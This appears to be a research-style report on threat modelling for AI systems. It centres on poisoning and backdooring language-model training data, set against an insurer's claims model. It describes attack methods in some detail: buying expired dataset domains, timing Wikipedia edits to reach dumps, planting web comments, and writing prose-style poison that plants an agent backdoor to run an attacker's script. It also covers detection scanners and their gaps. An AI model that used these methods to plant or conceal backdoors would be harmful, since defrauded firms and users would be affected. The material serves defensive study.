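|---|---|---|---|---|---|
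| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Customer losses | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that losing customers could be a strategic risk. They suggest letting clients choose between a cheaper, partly automated service and a more expensive one done entirely by experts.

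The simulated figures are hard to reconcile with the estimates. Five events at the highest estimated loss of 500,000 francs would cost 2.5 million, less than the pessimistic figure of almost 2.7 million. The other two rows have the same problem. A pessimistic case represents one result in five, but results above the product of the two upper limits should be rarer than that, because the ranges have a confidence level of 90 or 95%. The simulation seems to have drawn more events than the estimates allow. The paper also calls the results annualised, although the estimates cover ten years. The ranking of the three risks is plausible, but the amounts are best read as an illustration of the method.

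### Why the filter doesn't contradict the drawing

Drawing an element and deciding whether its threats matter are separate steps. The law firm in the case study could therefore filter out every threat from the development stage and still follow von der Assen and colleagues' recommendation to draw the provider's data collection. A firm that draws the training data and then sets it aside can write down its reason and revisit it. If the firm later fine-tunes a model on its letters, the reason no longer holds and the firm has to consider those threats again.

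The firm removed development-stage threats to its customer data because that data would not be used for training. This was sensible, but the reason doesn't apply to the data the provider had already used. The search apparently returned those threats because customer records are a type of data, and many threats in the catalogue apply to data in general. A broad search like this can return a training-stage threat even when the provider's training data is missing from the diagram, but the threat then appears next to the wrong asset, where the user has a good reason to dismiss it.

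The firm would need a different reason to set aside poisoning at the provider, and the case study contains one. Poisoning mainly threatens integrity, and an adviser reads every letter before it goes out. This reason is fairly good, though it depends on how carefully the adviser reads when busy.

The paper doesn't say whether the specialist drew the provider's data collection, and the company did not allow publication of its diagram. The healthcare test is also inconclusive, because the platform gathers its own clinical data, which belongs on the diagram in any case. Neither test compared diagrams with and without data collection. The recommendation therefore rests on the logic of the search, and there is no direct evidence yet that following it leads to better threat models.

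### Starting from the stages instead

An analyst can also begin with the stages of a model's life and ask how somebody could plant a backdoor at each one. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) sorts published attacks into six groups by the stage affected and the attacker's access. It calls each group an attack surface, so in its terms one system can have several.

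| Group | How the attacker plants the backdoor | What it means for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | Tampers with software used for training | The insurer's fine-tuning program contains other people's code |
| Outsourcing | Trains the model on the victim's behalf | Does not apply while the insurer does its own fine-tuning |
| Pre-trained model | Publishes a backdoored model, or alters a popular one and republishes it | The insurer downloads its model from a public hub |
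| Data collection | Plants examples in data that the victim gathers | Fraudsters' old claims are in the archive |
| Collaborative learning | Joins a group that trains a shared model and contributes bad data or updates | Applies only if the insurer trains a model jointly with other companies |
| Post-deployment | Changes the weights of a model already in use | Another program on the same server could alter the weights in memory |

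The groups differ greatly in what the attacker needs. Gao and colleagues consider outsourcing the easiest case because the attacker has the data and the model and controls the training. Code poisoning requires the least access because the attacker doesn't need to see the victim's data or model. Poisoning a single popular software package could affect a very large number of victims. Some attacks on data collection use correctly labeled examples, so a person checking them by eye finds nothing wrong.

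Suppose the insurer uses ThreatFinderAI on its full drawing. It would choose the sorting model as the key asset and integrity as the goal, because every fraudulent claim marked "pay at once" costs money. Based on what the catalogues contain, the search should return poisoning of the claims archive, poisoning of the provider's data, tampering with the model file, and attacks on the model in use, such as instructions hidden in the text of a claim. Using the law firm's filter here would be a serious mistake, because it would remove the threats to training.

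Both methods lead the insurer to the tampered model on the hub and the fraudsters' claims in the archive. The catalogue search covers far more kinds of harm. The six groups cover only backdoors, so they leave out hidden instructions in claims and the theft of policyholders' details. But the six groups don't depend on a diagram, so an insurer that forgot to draw its training software or its server would still have to consider both.

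The six groups omit the case that matters most to the insurer, in which an honest provider may have unknowingly trained its model on poisoned web pages. "Data collection" covers a victim who gathers poisoned data and trains a model on it, and "pre-trained model" covers a model that the attacker prepared or altered. An analyst who applies the list only to the insurer's own work would consider the archive under the first heading and a malicious upload under the second, and could easily miss this case. Applying the list again with the provider as the victim would cover it. "Data collection" then refers to the public web, and "code poisoning" refers to the provider's training software.

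The two methods work well together because the insurer can use the six groups to check its drawing before it starts the search. If a group applies to the insurer or the provider but matches no element on the drawing, the drawing is incomplete.

### How well do newer tools work?

Much of the recent work uses language models to generate threats instead of retrieving them from a fixed list. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes one such method for applications built on language models. It argues that the common threat-modelling tools need a lot of manual work and aren't adapted to these applications, and notes that nobody had validated methods for such applications in industry. According to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), ThreMoLIA's method combines stored threat catalogues with design documents and earlier threat models, then checks the quality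 of the threats the language model generates.

OWASP offers an assistant that identifies threats from users' answers to questions about their system. Users don't need a diagram, but the threats it identifies still depend on what they mention.

These tools are difficult to evaluate because there is no agreed set of correct answers. *Auspex* (2025), a paper on a threat-modelling assistant at JPMorgan Chase, describes an evaluation on eight of the bank's real systems. Experts had already produced a threat model for each system by hand, but the researchers could not use these to judge correctness because the bank's experts did not model threats in a uniform way. The researchers relied instead on the experts' feedback about how useful the assistant was. Von der Assen and colleagues had the same difficulty and also relied on expert judgement.

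A narrower task is easier to score. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested how well language models assign threats in 5G mobile networks to the six STRIDE categories. They compared general-purpose models with versions adapted to the field. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently, and the researchers judged none of the improvements sufficient for reliable threat modelling. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores will date quickly. The task also starts from threats already written down, whereas the insurer's difficulty is noticing them.

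A better language model won't necessarily make up for an incomplete diagram. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods before proposing a new one, lists dependence on the quality of the diagram among the well-known weaknesses of STRIDE, along with a sharp rise in the number of threats once a diagram becomes complicated. ThreatFinderAI shares the first weakness and uses filters to manage the second. A language model working from the same diagram might guess at a missing part from general knowledge, but a team would be unwise to count on it.

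A more promising form of testing uses deliberately vulnerable applications. Because their flaws are known, evaluators can count how many a threat model covers. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* contrasts this method with the usual practice of comparing a tool's output with an expert's model.

Researchers could use the same idea to test the advice to draw the provider's data collection. They could poison a small dataset, train a model on it and build an application around the model. One group of analysts would receive a diagram with the provider as an empty rectangle, and another would receive one that included the data sources. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group identified the poisoning route, how many irrelevant threats they listed, and whether they chose different precautions as a result.

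## Can outsiders tamper with the data a provider collects?

On the insurer's full drawing, a stranger with only a website can reach the model through the public web pages the provider collects. In practice, a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) has to fetch the stranger's text, which then has to get past the provider's filters.

### Who can write to each source

People can often add text to web pages they don't own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pre-training, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Most of those pages ran on WordPress, and when the researchers set up their own WordPress site with the default settings, a script could post comments without logging in. Advertisers also add text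 to other people's pages, but it never reaches the archive because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. On a code-sharing site such as GitHub, a stranger can't normally change a well-known project but can start a new one. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Slopinator that automatically creates new projects containing deliberately faulty code and uploads them.

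Only the sellers and their suppliers can tamper with licensed collections. A provider's records should name the data brokers it used, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). The coalition also wants providers to protect the record of how they mix their sources, for example 80% from highly trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. Somebody who secretly raised the share for forums would give the people who post there more influence over the model without changing the data itself.

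Paid labellers can tamper with training data without breaking in, because their job is to write it. Users can tamper with it too if the provider trains on their ratings of the model's answers. Google warns that people could spoil this feedback by deliberately encouraging wrong answers.

Training data that includes text generated by other models can cause problems even if nobody has tampered with it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, warns that a model trained on such text may inherit the other model's behaviours, biases and errors. The review found this problem in ten papers (13.9% of those it covered), none of which discussed the risk.

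### Expired web addresses and well-timed edits

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an attacker to do this, and neither requires much skill or money.

One attack works because many image datasets are lists of web links with captions, rather than the images themselves, partly because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and raise copyright problems. Everyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images again, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them. The buyer can put a different image at the old link while the caption stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users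 may get different images from the ones the maintainers saw.

They studied ten datasets and priced the available domains in July 2023. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links and some of the domains had already expired.

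The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged incoming requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They answered every request for an image with an error message, so nobody received altered data.

The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already tried this. In the CC3M dataset, they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different images, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, though they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images.

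The other route is to edit Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers on its live pages and instead publishes complete copies for download. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition twice a month. Volunteers may remove a bad edit within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the page first, the edit stays in that copy permanently.

The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a particular article. The program goes through the articles in order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia publishes the start time of each run. An article that came up three hours into the last run will come up about three hours into the next one:

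tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (sᵢ − s₀)

Here t₀ is when the new run starts and tᵢ is when it reaches article i, while s₀ and sᵢ are the corresponding times in the previous run. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

Carlini and colleagues allowed for a timing error of up to an hour and checked how long volunteers had taken to undo past edits. About 32% of those corrections took more than an hour. From this they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Editing is free, but bans and limits on rapid editing, which the estimate ignores, would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 had a higher figure than English, and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers used only public records and made no edits.

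### What the maintainers changed

Six of the image datasets now come with a digital fingerprint of each original picture, and the most popular download program can check them. The check stops split-view poisoning but also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Many of the mismatched images may be harmless copies that sites had resized or saved in another format. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints.

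For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and adding the corrections trusted volunteers make in the meantime. They estimated that the delay would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the copying procedure.

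The insurer's model learned from text, so the expired domains pose less risk to the insurer than they would to the buyer of an image model. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a developer who downloads an old crawl gets the text as it was at the time. An attacker could still buy an expired domain and wait for the next crawl, but the crawler might not visit it.

### Planting comments on ordinary pages

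Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset used for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available for it. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated the chances of an attacker who posts comments on ordinary pages without knowing which ones a provider will use. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

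= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of a million crawled pages, about 34,000 have comments. About 24,400 of those would still contain a planted comment after software stripped out the menus and layout, and about 1,300 of these would then pass the filters and end up in the training data.

An attacker who wants 250 documents in the final dataset, a number Graf and colleagues take from earlier backdoor experiments, would need roughly 190,000 attempts if they tried pages at random. Assuming that every comment stayed up and the crawler visited every page, an attacker who first searched for pages with comments would need only about 6,300 attempts, which an automated program could easily make.

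Those assumptions are generous to the attacker. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers replaced existing comments on stored pages with their own, so no spam filter or moderator could block the new ones. They acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach that figure.

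### Attempts and lapses outside the laboratory

Someone who can read training data hasn't necessarily changed it, and changed data doesn't necessarily affect a model. News reports often confuse these cases, so the table separates them.

| Case | Did outsiders have access? | Did anyone add or change data? | Was there an effect on a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain and crawler traps | Yes, through public web pages | Yes, in public web archives | None shown |
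| Polluted Chinese web pages | Yes, through public web pages | Probably, judging from the models' behaviour | Yes, but with no sign of an attack |
| False article about hot dogs | Yes, through a personal website | Not shown for training data | Chatbots repeated it, probably after a web search |
| Scale AI's open documents (2025) | Yes, and some files were editable | None reported | None reported |
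| Breach at Mercor (2026) | Hackers claim so | None reported | None reported |

Poison Fountain is a project that tries to spoil AI training. Futurism, citing a source in The Register, reports that it started around the beginning of 2026 and that its members work for major US AI companies. Participating website owners redirect crawlers to the project's server, which generates new text or code for every request. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these responses, checked 322 by hand, and found errors in 68% of those they checked, such as code that does the opposite of what it should. One sports report described a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

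Other website owners set traps that lead crawlers through an endless series of generated pages. They mainly want to waste the crawlers' time, but the nonsense on those pages can also end up in a dataset.

Some of this material has reached Common Crawl. From January to June 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. Of these, 495 came from a trap called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. An independent website that used Poison Fountain didn't appear in the archive, so there is little sign yet that material from the project's recruits is reaching it.

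Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a public pre-training dataset built from Common Crawl. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one page from Nepenthes. Poison Fountain is too recent to be in that version of the dataset. The researchers didn't train a model on any of the material, so its effect is unknown.

Propagandists have an obvious motive to try something similar. Graf and colleagues modelled their attacker on propaganda campaigns in which one operator controls many automated accounts. Their simulation shows that such a campaign could plausibly reach training data, but not that any has.

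A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood may have found it through a web search rather than learned it in training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of the tech reporters best at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for pre-training, so they almost certainly found the page through a live search. The insurer would have to worry about this kind of tampering only if its model could search the web.

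Better evidence that web pages can affect a model through training comes from pages not known to have been aimed at AI. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) infers that polluted Chinese web pages were widespread in the pre-training data of OpenAI's GPT models. The evidence is a set of odd Chinese tokens that the models handle badly. Given one, a model tends to produce others from the set. These tokens also appear repeatedly on a Chinese news page in mC4, a public web dataset. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the finding remains an inference, but it suggests that junk from the open web can get through a major provider's filters and affect its models.

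Data contractors have also had ordinary security failures. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, had left confidential material for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open. Some of the files were also editable, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). If an editable file contained instructions for labellers, a stranger could have changed the labels by rewriting those instructions, without access to the dataset. There is no report that anyone did this.

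Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It was breached through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that thousands of companies used to connect applications to AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group had planted code in LiteLLM to steal passwords and other credentials. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data.

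Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Contractors sued over their exposed personal data, and the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions.

These reports all describe theft and exposure, but stolen credentials often let a thief change data as well as read it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that anyone with write access to stored training data could make subtle changes to it. The insurer listed only the contractors as able to write to the labels, but the list should also include intruders who get in through the contractors' software.

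### What the filters remove

Providers filter web text mainly to get rid of junk. Their software extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, applies rules about form (such as a minimum length), and removes near-duplicates. Many providers also use a small model to score the quality of what remains.

Zhang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through the published filters of three open datasets. The table shows how much of each survived.

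| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine, another crawler trap | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of genuine technical documentation. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter. Genuine documentation fails this rule even more often because it is full of numbers and symbols. The comparison with unfiltered pages could mislead, because only 28.1% of those pages were in English and the filters discard other languages.

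Small changes in a page's form can affect whether it passes a filter more than its content does. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's trap and found that 91.9% of its pages passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed.

Deduplication works against attackers who reuse text. The blogger's trap served the same few pages under many addresses, so deduplication reduced its 179 captures to 55 different documents. Deduplication had almost no effect on Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text for each page or request.

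Filters for computer code performed worst. The published filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code was faulty both before and after filtering. To affect a real model, someone would first have to upload the code to a public project, because StarCoder2 was trained on code repositories, not web pages.

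Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters made the attack harder mostly by discarding pages of every kind, so an attacker could compensate by posting more. Some providers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed crude attacks such as repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company over another survived.

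Providers could do more. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of a page and flagging text that appears between one crawl and the next. Zhang and colleagues found the three sites in Common Crawl by watching the forums where people announce their poisoning sites, and they suggest that providers do the same.

The insurer can't tell whether its provider does any of this. Companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store, and the filters in these experiments all belong to open projects, so a commercial provider's filters could be much better or much worse. Providers also have a good reason for secrecy, because an attacker can run published filters on their own computer and adjust the text until it passes. Graf and colleagues assume that their attacker will do this.

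Even with a detailed description of the filters, the insurer wouldn't know what got through them. Zhang and colleagues could find the Nepenthes page because FineWeb is public and Common Crawl had stored the same page with the same timestamp. Only the provider can search a private dataset this way.

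## Does tampered training data still do harm in the customer's system?

Text planted by an outsider can get past the filters and still do no harm. To harm the insurer, it has to change the model's behaviour, and that change has to survive both the provider's post-training and the insurer's own fine-tuning. If the planted behaviour is a backdoor, someone also has to get the trigger into the model's input.

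That last step is easy against the insurer, because a fraudster who knows the trigger can type it into the accident description on a claim form. Some poisoning needs no trigger. A bias towards one company's products, for example, affects everyone who asks about them.

### How many documents does it take?

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly used 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which would be a billion tokens in a trillion-token dataset. By this measure, large models look safer because they train on more text, so an attacker has to write more poisoned text.

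Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest had more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

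Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

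One hundred tampered documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at all four model sizes and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The attack worked no better on the smallest model, even though the tampered share of its data was more than 20 times as large.

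Souly and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another possible reason, based on the training formula, is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so even if the provider adds many more, few will contradict the planted rule.

The researchers also taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

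They found the same thing in fine-tuning, which concerns the insurer more directly. They planted a backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that made the models comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. If fraudsters planted claims that shared an odd phrase, the insurer couldn't count on a huge archive of honest claims to dilute their effect.

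The 250-document result has limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an insurer would notice it at once. The largest dataset in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, while the one Ai2 released with Olmo 3 is more than 20 times that size. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their pre-trained models through realistic post-training, so they don't claim to have shown a complete attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated way of leaking data.

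Anthropic, which took part in the study, also thinks the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the dataset, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### Does later training remove the poison?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data persist in a finished chatbot. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied ordinary post-training. Three of the four planted behaviours survived, but safety training overwrote a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The most persistent attack, which made the model produce gibberish, still worked when they cut the poison to 0.001% of the data.

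That left open whether an attacker could plant something more useful than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it when the trigger appeared. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

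The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. The post-training data was clean, and in the last stage the agent practised command-line tasks that a program could check.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The other stated the rule linking the trigger to the command as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. The prose version worked far better. They attribute this to clean post-training, which can replace a habit of answering in a certain way but leaves a false belief uncorrected. The prose version is also harder to filter out of the data, because a technical note looks much less suspicious than a fake chat.

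They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. The file path trigger was much more effective, and it worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a backdoor triggered by its own name, which probably appears in most of its claims.

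Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a milder kind of poison. They planted text favouring one company over a rival (Boeing over Airbus, for example) and used no trigger. Before post-training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Post-training reduced that gap to 2.6 points. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the gap fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4.

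The table compares the results for the largest model in each study, with 0.1% poison.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Largest model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Writes gibberish | Fixed string | 7 billion | Survived |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Repeats its private prompt | Fixed string | 7 billion | Survived |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Complies with harmful requests | Fixed string | 7 billion | No measurable effect |
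| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Prefers a product or a false fact | None | 7 billion | Survived |
| Graf and colleagues | Prefers one company | None | 1.3 billion | Mostly faded |
| Hu and colleagues | Runs the attacker's script | Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Runs the attacker's script | Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% of prompts |

Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% figure by giving the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counting it as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. If every try had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per try would produce that figure. They defend the measure by arguing that a real agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker only has to succeed once. That is fair for an agent that works all day, but a fraudster who submits one claim would care about the chance on a single try.

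Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, so Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that larger models lose a general bias more easily. Both could be right, because ordinary post-training may correct a bias that affects many answers but rarely change a rule about one unusual string. However, the two studies used different training methods, and neither trained a model as large as those companies now buy.

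The harm also depends on how many poisoned documents reach the training data. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that roughly one planted comment in 25 gets into the final dataset if the attacker posts only on pages with comment sections, so planting that many documents would take more than 12 million comments. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which would take about 63,000 comments. With that smaller amount, the agent ran the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, again within 32 tries. This result comes from a single training run.

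Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment can't show whether this attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. On a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, the number of documents needed would differ by a factor of 59 between the two cases. Until somebody tests this, it isn't safe to combine the two studies and conclude that 250 documents are enough to hijack an agent.

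The insurer's own fine-tuning is another round of training, and its effect is hard to predict because it can either weaken a planted behaviour or bring it out. Souly and colleagues found that further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly showed in the pre-trained model and emerged only after clean example conversations had taught the model to act as an agent. None of these experiments ended with fine-tuning for a narrow task like sorting claims.

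Training a model specifically to stop misbehaving can also backfire. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, such training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. The bad behaviour remained and became harder to find.

### Traits that pass from model to model

A provider may also train on text that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that such text can carry a trait that no reader would find in it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than before.

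The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly ill-behaved after training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still picked up some of the bad behaviour.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers think it occurs because two copies of one model have nearly the same parameters, so training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's and transfers other traits too. Fine-tuning a model on text from another model with the same base is common practice.

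An attacker can also pass on a backdoor deliberately. The TrojAI report describes a method in which a small backdoored teacher model transfers its backdoor to a larger student model during fine-tuning. The method aligns the two models' internal workings, so it requires much more control than publishing a few web pages.

This is another reason for the insurer to draw a teacher model separately and note which base model it came from. A filter on the generated text can catch false statements and malicious code, but it would not have flagged the owl-loving model's numbers.

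### What can a customer detect?

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents also never produced the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks.

A customer who has the weights can inspect the model for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner starts by prompting the model with the hidden markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. Models memorise some of their training data, and this prompt tends to make a backdoored model repeat pieces of the data that planted the backdoor. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind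 the scanner, reports that the leaked text often includes a complete poisoned example with its trigger.

The scanner then tests fragments of the leaked text as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In one of Microsoft's examples, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and its first few letters might be enough. Finally, the scanner gives the user a ranked list of suspected triggers.

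The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, AI News reports. It also recovered working triggers for most of a smaller group of models that wrote insecure code. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

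Microsoft's researchers added the backdoors to existing models themselves, using fine-tuning in the cases they describe. A model may memorize a few hundred documents scattered through trillions of tokens less strongly, so a clean scan is weaker evidence against poisoned pre-training than the 88% figure suggests. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

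The scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a meaning instead of a particular string. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that answers gushing praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. When they applied the scanner's approach to it, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned data. A fraudster might prefer such a trigger, perhaps a particular kind of accident story, because no single phrase would reveal it.

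Haselhorst and colleagues instead take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, since the trigger almost never appears in those prompts. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for the groups on which the models differ most.

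On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ten most suspicious groups scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model and 0.34 for a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. A random order scores about 0.01. The method found prompts close to the trigger partly because the researchers had added a few groups of them by hand, assuming that any large collection would contain them. An insurer that doesn't know what to look for might not find such prompts.

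Defenders who know what a backdoor does may still not be able to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger with a particular meaning, such as "the year is 2028". This worked on toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

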